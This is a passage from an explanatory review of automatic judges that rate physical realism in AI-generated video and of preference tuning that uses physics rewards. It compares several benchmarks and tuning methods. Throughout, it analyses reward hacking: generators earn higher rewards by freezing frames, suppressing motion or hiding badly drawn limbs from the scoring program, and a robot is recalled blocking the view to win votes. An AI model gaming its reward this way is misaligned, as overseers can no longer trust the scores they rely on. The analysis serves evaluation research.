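VideoPhy-2-AutoEval has the opposite fault. Bansal and colleagues trained this judge, a vision-language model, on people's ratings of generated clips. Tragoudaras and colleagues tested it on their real recordings of simple experiments, such as dropped balls and pendulums, and on clips that nine models had generated from the same opening frames. The judge rated each clip's physics from 1 to 5 and decided whether the clip followed a stated physical rule. A clip passed if it scored at least 4 and the judge decided that it followed the rule.

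| Result | Real recordings | Generated clips |
|---|---|---|
| Average physics score (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.53 |
| Followed the physical rule | 58.5% | 51.1% |
| Passed both tests | 23.6% | 13.9% |

A good judge would have passed nearly all the real recordings, but this one failed every real projectile, bouncing ball, sliding book, collision and rolling can. This is partly because of the pass mark, since a clip also fails if the judge can't determine whether it follows the rule. The recordings may also look unlike the clips that Bansal and colleagues used to train the judge. But neither explanation accounts for the sliding books, where the judge rated 82.8 percent of the generated clips as following the rule and only 40.0 percent of the real ones.

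A harsh judge can still be useful for training. Preference tuning depends on the difference between the rewards of two clips from the same prompt, and taking a point off every score doesn't change that difference. A judge harms training when it penalises correct motion more than incorrect motion.

Tuning can amplify a small difference in reward, so a judge that scores floating throws only slightly above realistic ones could make floating throws much more common. The generator's reward would rise as its videos became less physically realistic, much as a model tuned with VisionReward could gain reward by freezing the picture.

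If a judge fails every realistic throw and every floating one, a pass-or-fail reward is the same for both, so it can't train the generator to favor either kind.

### What agreement with people means

Newer judges agree better with human ratings, although the figures are easy to misread. *PhyGround* introduced PhyJudge-9B, which its researchers trained on their annotators' scores for seven of the eight video models. They tested it on clips from the eighth, Veo 3.1, and measured its relative bias:

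relative bias = |average judge score − average human score| ÷ average human score

If people give a set of clips an average score of 3.6 and a judge averages 3.0, the judge's relative bias is 0.6 ÷ 3.6, or about 17 percent. The researchers calculated this separately for each law and for general quality, then combined the results. PhyJudge-9B had a relative bias of 3.3 percent, compared with 16.6 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

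These figures compare averages, so they don't show how accurate a judge is on individual clips. If people give one clip a 5 and another a 1, a judge that reverses the two scores or gives both clips a 3 has a relative bias of zero. Low bias is useful for estimating a video model's average quality, but a reward has to distinguish between individual clips.

PhyJudge-9B also had an advantage in this test because it had learned in training how these annotators use the scale. Gemini and Claude may have been stricter or more lenient for reasons unrelated to their ability to detect errors. As in *Physion-Eval*, more reasoning didn't reliably help. When Claude Opus 4.7 had to write out its reasons before giving a score, its bias rose to 29.8 percent.

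*PhyRubric* (November 2026) is more informative because it compares scores clip by clip. Chen and colleagues trained PhyRubric-Judge, based on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, and compared it with other judges on their benchmark's clips. The table shows how well each judge's scores matched the benchmark's human-checked scores.

| Judge | Correlation for physics | Passing clip ranked above failing clip | Correlation for semantic adherence |
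|---|---|---|---|
| PhyRubric-Judge | 0.32 | 68% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.31 | 68% | 0.60 |
| VideoPhy-2-AutoEval | 0.23 | 63% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion parameters | 0.14 | 57% | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 0.02 | 53% | 0.46 |

The squared correlation is the share of variation that the two sets of scores have in common, and for the two best judges it is only about 10 percent. The middle column shows how often a judge gives a clip that passed on physics a higher score than one that failed. Each of these two judges does so about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

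The best judges are much better at telling whether a clip matches its prompt than whether it shows the event correctly. A developer who combined the two scores into one reward would therefore have a fairly good signal for prompt match but a weak one for correctness.

Training raised the small model's physics correlation from 0.02 to 0.32. But the judge receives only 16 frames from a five- or six-second clip, about one every third of a second. If a ball comes out from behind a screen a tenth of a second too early, there may be no frame that shows it. The correlation was also lower for video models absent from the training data (0.29) than for those included (0.35). This matters when the judge is used as a reward, because tuning can change a generator until its clips no longer resemble those the judge was trained on.

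### Learning the raters' omissions

An automatic judge that agrees more closely with people may not be better at catching the errors they miss. Training a judge on human scores adjusts it to predict those scores. Suppose 100 clips contain a ball that reappears slightly too early, and the raters give all of them full marks. A judge that marks every clip down is right about the physics, but all 100 of its scores disagree with the raters' scores. Training pushes it to ignore the early ball, and it will then appear to have improved when tested against the same raters' scores.

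Average ratings can retain some information about errors that most raters miss. If one rater in five notices the early ball and gives the clip a 2 while the others give it a 5, the average is 4.4, so a judge trained on averages can learn that this error lowers the score. It might also learn from obvious cases that objects shouldn't vanish, then recognise a disappearance that raters missed. But every missed disappearance in the training data trains it to treat vanishing objects as acceptable.

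Chen and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their training labels come from the benchmark's AI agent and its checklists instead of people's ratings. But the agent also misses violations, and people checked only the benchmark labels. If it missed violations at the same rate in the 3,788 training clips as in the benchmark, it missed roughly 900 there. Those were probably also brief or small, so PhyRubric-Judge may have learned to ignore the same kinds of errors that people tend to overlook.

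An automatic judge can also lose marks for noticing something that people missed. In one *PhyGround* example, a teapot turns on a stand in front of a mirror. People gave its reflection an average score of 4.7 and its shadow 4.3, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both a 1. Gemini wrote that the reflected spout pointed away from the mirror when the real one pointed towards it, and that the shadow turned with the stand although the light stayed still. *PhyGround* presents Gemini's answer as a misreading of a plausible scene.

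That may well be right, since these models often describe things that aren't there. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro blamed a nonexistent shadow in the clip of swelling ice. But if the teapot clip shows what the model described, both of its complaints about the teapot identify real violations. When a spout points at a mirror, its reflection points back towards it. Untrained viewers also had particular trouble with optics in *Physion-Eval*, so high human ratings don't prove that the clip is free of errors.

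### Violations with known answers

Researchers can avoid relying on raters by adding physics violations to videos themselves. Reka does this in PhysicalRealismBench, whose 250 pairs of simulated clips contain five kinds of violation: objects move without a cause, vanish, pass through each other, change shape, or defy gravity. The correct answer comes from the program that made the clip, so an error counts even if no person would notice it.

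To get credit for finding a violation, a judge has to name the broken law, the object and the frames in which it happened. Reka combines these results into an F1 score, which penalises both missed violations and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × correct finds ÷ (2 × correct finds + false alarms + misses)

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 39.5 percent, about what a judge would get if it found 100 of the 250 violations and raised 156 false alarms. The result needs independent confirmation because it comes from a company post that still has the placeholders "X to Y" where the range of scores across models should be.

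These known answers can also train a judge. Zhao and colleagues used 660 of their matched pairs to train two small open models to describe what they observed before explaining and judging it. The models' scores on the test pairs rose from about 13 or 14 percent to 42 and 46 percent, higher than those of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the nine pairs in which something appeared or disappeared, neither model got any right before training. Afterward, one got two right and the other got three.

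That is good progress from a small training set, although both models still failed on more than half of the pairs. The researchers edited some clips and made others with a video generator, so the models may have learned to recognise traces of editing or generation. Experts looked for unintended clues, but a network can use traces that people can't see. But the researchers also report gains on IntPhys2, a separate test, which suggests the models learned something more general.

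Direct measurement, as in Morpheus, doesn't need a vision-language model to judge the physics. When Tragoudaras and colleagues added small errors to the tracked positions or removed up to a fifth of them, Morpheus's total score changed by no more than 3 percent. Direct measurement can also detect a slightly wrong acceleration that a rater would accept. However, someone has to choose the correct equation for each type of scene. The program then trains a small network for 200,000 steps to fit the motion, which would be slow for a reward that scores many thousands of clips.

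Both methods cover a narrow range of scenes. Morpheus needs solid objects, a fixed camera and motion across the picture rather than towards the viewer. Reka uses slow-moving objects because judges systematically missed violations in very fast motion. It includes 50 clips in which an object passes behind something and reappears normally, but none in which the object reappears wrongly.

Neither method tests melting, boiling, reflections or shadows. PriorPair is broader and includes a campfire burning underwater, but experts approved a clip only if they could see the violation. The judges that rely least on human eyesight therefore work mainly on moving solids, which were among the easiest third-person scenes for untrained viewers to judge.

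## Can tuning on better ratings or physics rewards repair the errors?

Developers can improve the training signal by collecting cleaner ratings, using real footage as the preferred example, or measuring the motion in a model's clips. Studies of all three approaches report better scores, but few of those scores count physics violations. The strongest evidence that tuning repairs errors comes from *PhyMotion*, which rewards a model when the people in its clips move in physically possible ways. But its models also produced much less motion after tuning, so they may have improved partly by avoiding movement.

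### Cleaner labels

In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had annotators watch one clip at a time and mark it pass or fail on physical plausibility, deformed subjects or match to the prompt, a simpler task than choosing between two clips. The training set has 250,000 clips.

In one test, five people judged the same material using both pass-or-fail labels and comparisons. They agreed more on the pass-or-fail labels (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49) than on the comparisons (0.35). That consistency is useful for training, though raters can agree on a wrong label.

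To train the reward model, the researchers pair any passing clip with any failing one, even when the two come from different prompts. They also pair passing clips with each other and treat these pairs as ties. If g is the gap between the two rewards, the loss for a tie is:

tie loss = −½ log σ(g) − ½ log σ(−g)

The loss is lowest, at about 0.69, when the two rewards are equal. A gap of 3 raises it to about 1.55, so training pushes all passing clips toward the same score.

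Without the ties, a reward model can give some passing clips very high scores for a feature that has little to do with quality, and the generator then learns to produce that feature. Including the ties raised the reward model's accuracy only from 77.6 to 78.3 percent, but it made a clear difference to the generator, HunyuanVideo.

| HunyuanVideo | Motion quality (VideoReward) | Human fidelity (VBench-2.0) |
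|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | −0.098 | 0.843 |
| Tuned on VideoReward's own motion score | 0.161 | 0.870 |
| Tuned on the new reward, without ties | 0.172 | 0.869 |
| Tuned on the new reward, with ties | 0.330 | 0.900 |

The version with ties beat the model tuned on VideoReward's motion score even when VideoReward scored the clips, so it probably learned more than the quirks of its own reward. But both measures in the table are automatic. VideoReward was trained on people's ratings, so it may miss the same errors as the new reward, and human fidelity measures how well a clip depicts people.

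The ties can't help with errors that annotators miss, because they train the reward model to score a correct clip the same as one in which a vase vanishes unnoticed.

The labels could also encourage avoidance, because the passing and failing clips aren't matched for amount of motion, as DenseDPO's pairs are. The main results don't include dynamic degree, a check that the events took place, or a human comparison of the tuned model's clips, so the higher scores could come from repair or from avoidance.

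### Real footage as the winner

*Hierarchical Fine-grained Preference Optimization for Physically Plausible Video Generation* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes PhysHPO, a form of DPO that doesn't need raters to label preferences. It always prefers a real video to a clip that the model made from the same caption. When people choose between clips, the effects of an error that nobody sees tend to cancel out. With PhysHPO, an error such as a vanishing vase appears only in the rejected clips, because vases don't vanish in unedited footage, so training discourages the error even if nobody sees it.

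The researchers started with 433,523 captioned videos. Two vision-language models removed animation and other footage that wasn't real, which left 266,931. A language model then scored how clearly the captions described motion, heat and light. Removing videos that scored too low or were too similar to others left 21,085.

For each real video, the model makes three clips, and the one that looks most like the real video becomes the loser. A second loser comes from a caption with some words hidden, so it tends to leave things out. PhysHPO adds three more comparisons to this basic one:

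- It compares the real video with a copy in which the first two and last two frames have been replaced, so that the model pays attention to how an event begins and ends.
- It compares the optical flow of the real and generated clips. Optical flow is a map of how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next, so this comparison depends less on appearance.
- It keeps the real video but changes the caption to describe the generated clip, and trains the model to match the video with its true caption.

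The table shows the share of clips that passed VideoPhy on both physics and match to the prompt, and the physics score on PhyGenBench, which has 160 prompts about mechanics, optics, heat and materials.

| Model | VideoPhy, before | Ordinary DPO, same data | PhysHPO | PhyGenBench, before | PhysHPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 18.6% | 19.2% | 25.9% | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 39.6% | 41.3% | 45.9% | 0.45 | 0.61 |
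| HunyuanVideo | 33.4% | not given | 41.6% | 0.46 | 0.54 |

VideoPhy has 344 prompts, so with one clip per prompt, a gain of 6 to 8 points in a single model could be due to chance, but similar gains in three models are much less likely to be. Ordinary DPO on the same data gained only 1 or 2 points, which suggests that the extra comparisons matter more than the choice of footage.

The score is independent of the training signal, because the judge that produced it played no part in choosing winners. A model also can't easily pass VideoPhy by leaving out the event, since the clip has to match its prompt. But this requirement makes it hard to tell how much of the gain comes from better physics and how much from better prompt following. PhysHPO also did better than ordinary fine-tuning on prompts that asked for the impossible, such as a ceramic cup that vanishes from a table, which shows that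 it improved prompt following.

PhyGenBench's score leaves out prompt matching, so better prompt following is less likely to inflate it. But a clip may score well because the difficult event never happens, as *PhyRubric* found when it included clips with missing events. Scores rose on both benchmarks, which is mildly encouraging because the benchmarks have opposite weaknesses. However, Chen and colleagues used the same automatic judge for both, taken from the VideoPhy project. That project's later judge failed most of the real recordings in Morpheus.

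Fifteen volunteers also scored clips, with a separate question about physical commonsense, and PhysHPO scored higher than the alternatives. The volunteers didn't supply the training signal, so their scores are independent evidence that the physics looks better. But the scores can't show whether errors that viewers overlook became less common.

PhysHPO's main results combine dynamic degree with other VBench measures, so we can't tell whether the models lost motion. There is some reason to expect they didn't, because the selection favoured captions that described physical events. In one example, it distinguished a scene of someone stirring from a shot in which only the camera moved.

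### When real footage makes a model stiller

Training on real clips doesn't always preserve motion. In one experiment in *SHIFT*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Stable Video Diffusion, a model that animates a still picture, ordinary extra training on about 4,000 real clips. Its dynamic degree fell from 0.67 to 0.33. Wu and colleagues saw almost no loss of motion after training their model on about 55,000 real videos. The smaller collection may explain the difference, or staying still may be easier for a model that starts from a picture.

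SHIFT tries to prevent this with a reward based on motion alone. One part of the reward checks neighbouring frames. It starts from the idea that a point on a moving object should keep roughly the same brightness:

δ = ∂I/∂t + u × ∂I/∂x + v × ∂I/∂y

I is brightness, and u and v are the horizontal and vertical speeds of that part of the picture. The first term is the change in brightness at a fixed place, and the other two are the change that the motion should produce. The terms cancel and δ is zero when a ball rolls past and its surface stays the same, but not when its surface flickers.

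Ye and colleagues found that the obvious reward, making δ as small as possible, produced blurry, static video. Nothing changes in a frozen picture, so the formula gives a δ of zero everywhere. Rewarding a physical measure can therefore train a model to avoid motion, even when the measure doesn't depend on human judgment.

Instead, they trained a network to recognise what δ looks like in real footage, where changing light and camera noise keep it above zero. A second network tracks randomly chosen points through the whole clip, including whether each point is visible, which could in principle help it detect an object that reappears in the wrong place. The generator is rewarded when these networks classify its clips as real, and it also trains on real clips to keep its output from drifting away from them.

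During tuning, the reward networks keep training on the generator's newest clips, so they can learn to detect any that wrongly earn high rewards. The table shows why this continued training matters.

| Version of the reward | Motion (VBench) | Appearance (VBench) |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 85.89 | 83.68 |
| Neighbouring frames only, fixed | 91.01 | 81.62 |
| The same with a smaller network, fixed | 94.72 | 77.27 |
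| Both rewards, fixed | 89.31 | 82.48 |
| Both rewards, updated during tuning | 86.98 | 83.63 |

(The last two versions also use matching noise levels for real and generated clips, which makes training more stable.)

The highest motion score came with the worst appearance. The researchers attribute the score to texture artifacts that the smaller network scored wrongly, rather than to better movement. A higher automatic motion score therefore doesn't show that a model is depicting more of the action in its prompts, since some of the measured motion may be flicker.

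In the main comparison, SHIFT raised the motion score from 85.89 to 86.70. That score combines dynamic degree with smoothness and lack of flicker, but a separate measure of motion strength held steady (4.39 before tuning and 4.40 after). On the larger model Wan 2.2, the motion score rose from 86.25 to 86.45 and motion strength fell from 2.96 to 2.93. These changes are very small. SHIFT shows that a model can learn from real footage without its videos becoming still, which ordinary training failed to do, but its main tests give little evidence of repair because they don't count physics violations.

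### Measuring the body

*PhyMotion* takes a more direct approach for clips of people. A program reconstructs the person's body in three dimensions, and a physics simulator works out what forces the movement would require. The reward is the average of three scores between 0 and 1:

reward = (kinematic score + contact score + dynamic score) ÷ 3

The kinematic score falls when joints turn too fast, bend too far or pass through the body. The contact score covers poor balance and feet that slide, float or sink into the floor. The dynamic score falls when a movement needs implausible forces or too much effort. Unlike the raters in Christiano and colleagues' study, a simulator can estimate torque, so this reward can penalise a movement that looks fine but would be too much for human joints.

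The researchers used the reward to tune two small models, Causal Forcing and FastWan. For each prompt, a model made 24 clips, and training favoured those with higher rewards.

| Measure | Causal Forcing, before | After | FastWan, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematic score | 0.927 | 0.982 | 0.908 | 0.982 |
| Contact score | 0.739 | 0.809 | 0.734 | 0.805 |
| Dynamic score | 0.948 | 0.988 | 0.916 | 0.952 |
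| Physical commonsense (VideoPhy's judge, 1 to 5) | 4.06 | 4.29 | 3.90 | 4.39 |
| Dynamic degree (VBench) | 0.631 | 0.411 | 0.928 | 0.420 |

The first three rows measure the reward itself, so they mainly show that training worked. The fourth is independent of the reward, but it comes from an automatic judge that may also give higher scores to clips in which less happens. The last row shows a large loss of motion. Dynamic degree fell less, to 0.570, when the researchers instead tuned Causal Forcing on VideoReward's motion score, which comes from human ratings.

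The published formulas suggest a reason. Part of the dynamic score is:

effort score = max(0, 1 − effort ÷ 10,000)

The effort measure adds up torque times speed over the whole clip, so a gentle dance scores higher than an energetic one even if a person could perform both. The balance measure counts every frame with neither foot on the ground as a complete failure, even in the middle of a real jump. Only feet count as support, so a perfect handstand fails too. A generator can raise these scores by making its people move less or keep their feet on the floor.

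### Did people see an improvement?

Human comparisons favoured the tuned version of Causal Forcing. Paid research assistants from the researchers' lab, none of them authors, chose between clips on body structure, balance and natural movement. The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a larger lead means a higher expected share of wins. Tuning raised the model from 1553 to 1621. A lead of 68 points corresponds to winning about 60 percent of the time:

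1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−68 ÷ 400)) = 0.60

The tuned model rated slightly higher than Wan 2.2's 14-billion-parameter version, which is about ten times its size, but the 17-point gap could be due to chance.

These judgments came from people rather than from the reward, but the reward influenced which clips those people saw. The researchers left out pairs in which both clips scored very high on their physics measure. Because the tuned model usually scores high, this mostly removed its comparisons with rivals that also did well, which may have made its lead look larger.

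Raters may also have given it some credit for moving less. In an earlier set of 1,200 comparisons between clips from six models, people slightly favoured the stiller clip, with a weak negative correlation between their choices and dynamic degree (−0.135). The ratings on each separate question also have an uncertainty of 33 to 39 points per model, which is large compared with the gains of 58 to 79 points. The combined ratings are more precise, though three answers about the same pair of clips aren't fully independent.

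### Did the requested action still happen?

*PhyMotion* found a loss of motion and, unusually, checked for avoidance. It used Gemini to assess whether the person in each clip performed the action in the prompt. Separately, three people judged the speed of movement in 250 clips from Causal Forcing and 250 from its tuned version.

| Result | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Full action performed | 13.9% | 21.5% |
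| Part of the action performed | 40.4% | 36.3% |
| Action not performed | 45.7% | 42.3% |
| Movement too fast or jittery | 10% | 4% |
| Normal speed | 88% | 87% |
| Movement too slow | 3% | 8% |

The share of complete actions rose by more than half after tuning, which suggests that tuning did not mainly teach the model to leave out difficult actions. Most clips still showed the action incompletely or not at all. An automatic judge made these assessments, but such judges are better at matching clips to prompts than at assessing physics, so the result deserves some weight. Part of the lost motion was probably unwanted jitter.

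The rise in slow clips shows that some of it wasn't. The researchers acknowledge that isolated clips still suppress motion or simplify a difficult action, and they call their example reward hacking. They suggest adding a reward for completing the action or for the amount of movement.

Dynamic degree fell by 55 percent for FastWan and 35 percent for Causal Forcing, but the human ratings and the checks on action and speed cover only Causal Forcing. FastWan's better physics scores could therefore come largely from the people in its videos moving less.

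### Which results count as repair?

To show that tuning repairs errors, a study must find fewer violations afterwards in clips that still show the same action. The table summarises the evidence on each condition.

| Tuned model | Evidence of better physics | Amount of motion | Requested event |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoliReward | Automatic scores for motion and human figures | Not in the main results | Not in the main results |
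| PhysHPO | Automatic judge and 15 volunteers | Only within a combined score | Partly covered by VideoPhy |
| SHIFT | No direct measure in the main tests | About the same | Not in the main results |
| *PhyMotion*, Causal Forcing | Body measurements, automatic judge and human comparisons | Down 35% | Full actions up, according to Gemini |
| *PhyMotion*, FastWan | Body measurements and automatic judge | Down 55% | No check |

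None of these results meets the full test, because none includes a blind expert count of violations before and after tuning. The tuned Causal Forcing model comes closest. Its measured body errors fell, people preferred its movement, and more of its clips showed the whole action. This is most likely a mixture of repair and avoidance. PhysHPO is the next best case, since its gains appeared in three models and its volunteers did not contribute to the training signal, but a loss of motion remains possible.

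Human preference alone is limited evidence that tuning has repaired physics errors. Proprio refines clips as it generates them and uses no preference tuning, yet volunteers preferred its physics in about two thirds of comparisons between clips that began with the same image. That is higher than the 60 percent implied by the tuned Causal Forcing model's lead, although the clips and questions were different. The Proprio result also shows that clips can look more plausible without the generator learning anything from preferences.

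A reward that doesn't depend on human viewing removes one incentive to hide errors from viewers, but it can create an incentive to hide them from the program that computes the reward. When an arm or leg is hidden, the program behind *PhyMotion* estimates its position from neighbouring frames and information about normal bodies. The researchers warn that this can conceal visual defects. A generator could earn a higher reward by putting a badly drawn arm behind another dancer, much as OpenAI's robot earned votes by putting its hand in front of the object. There is no sign that the tuned models learned to do this, but the published tests don't measure it.
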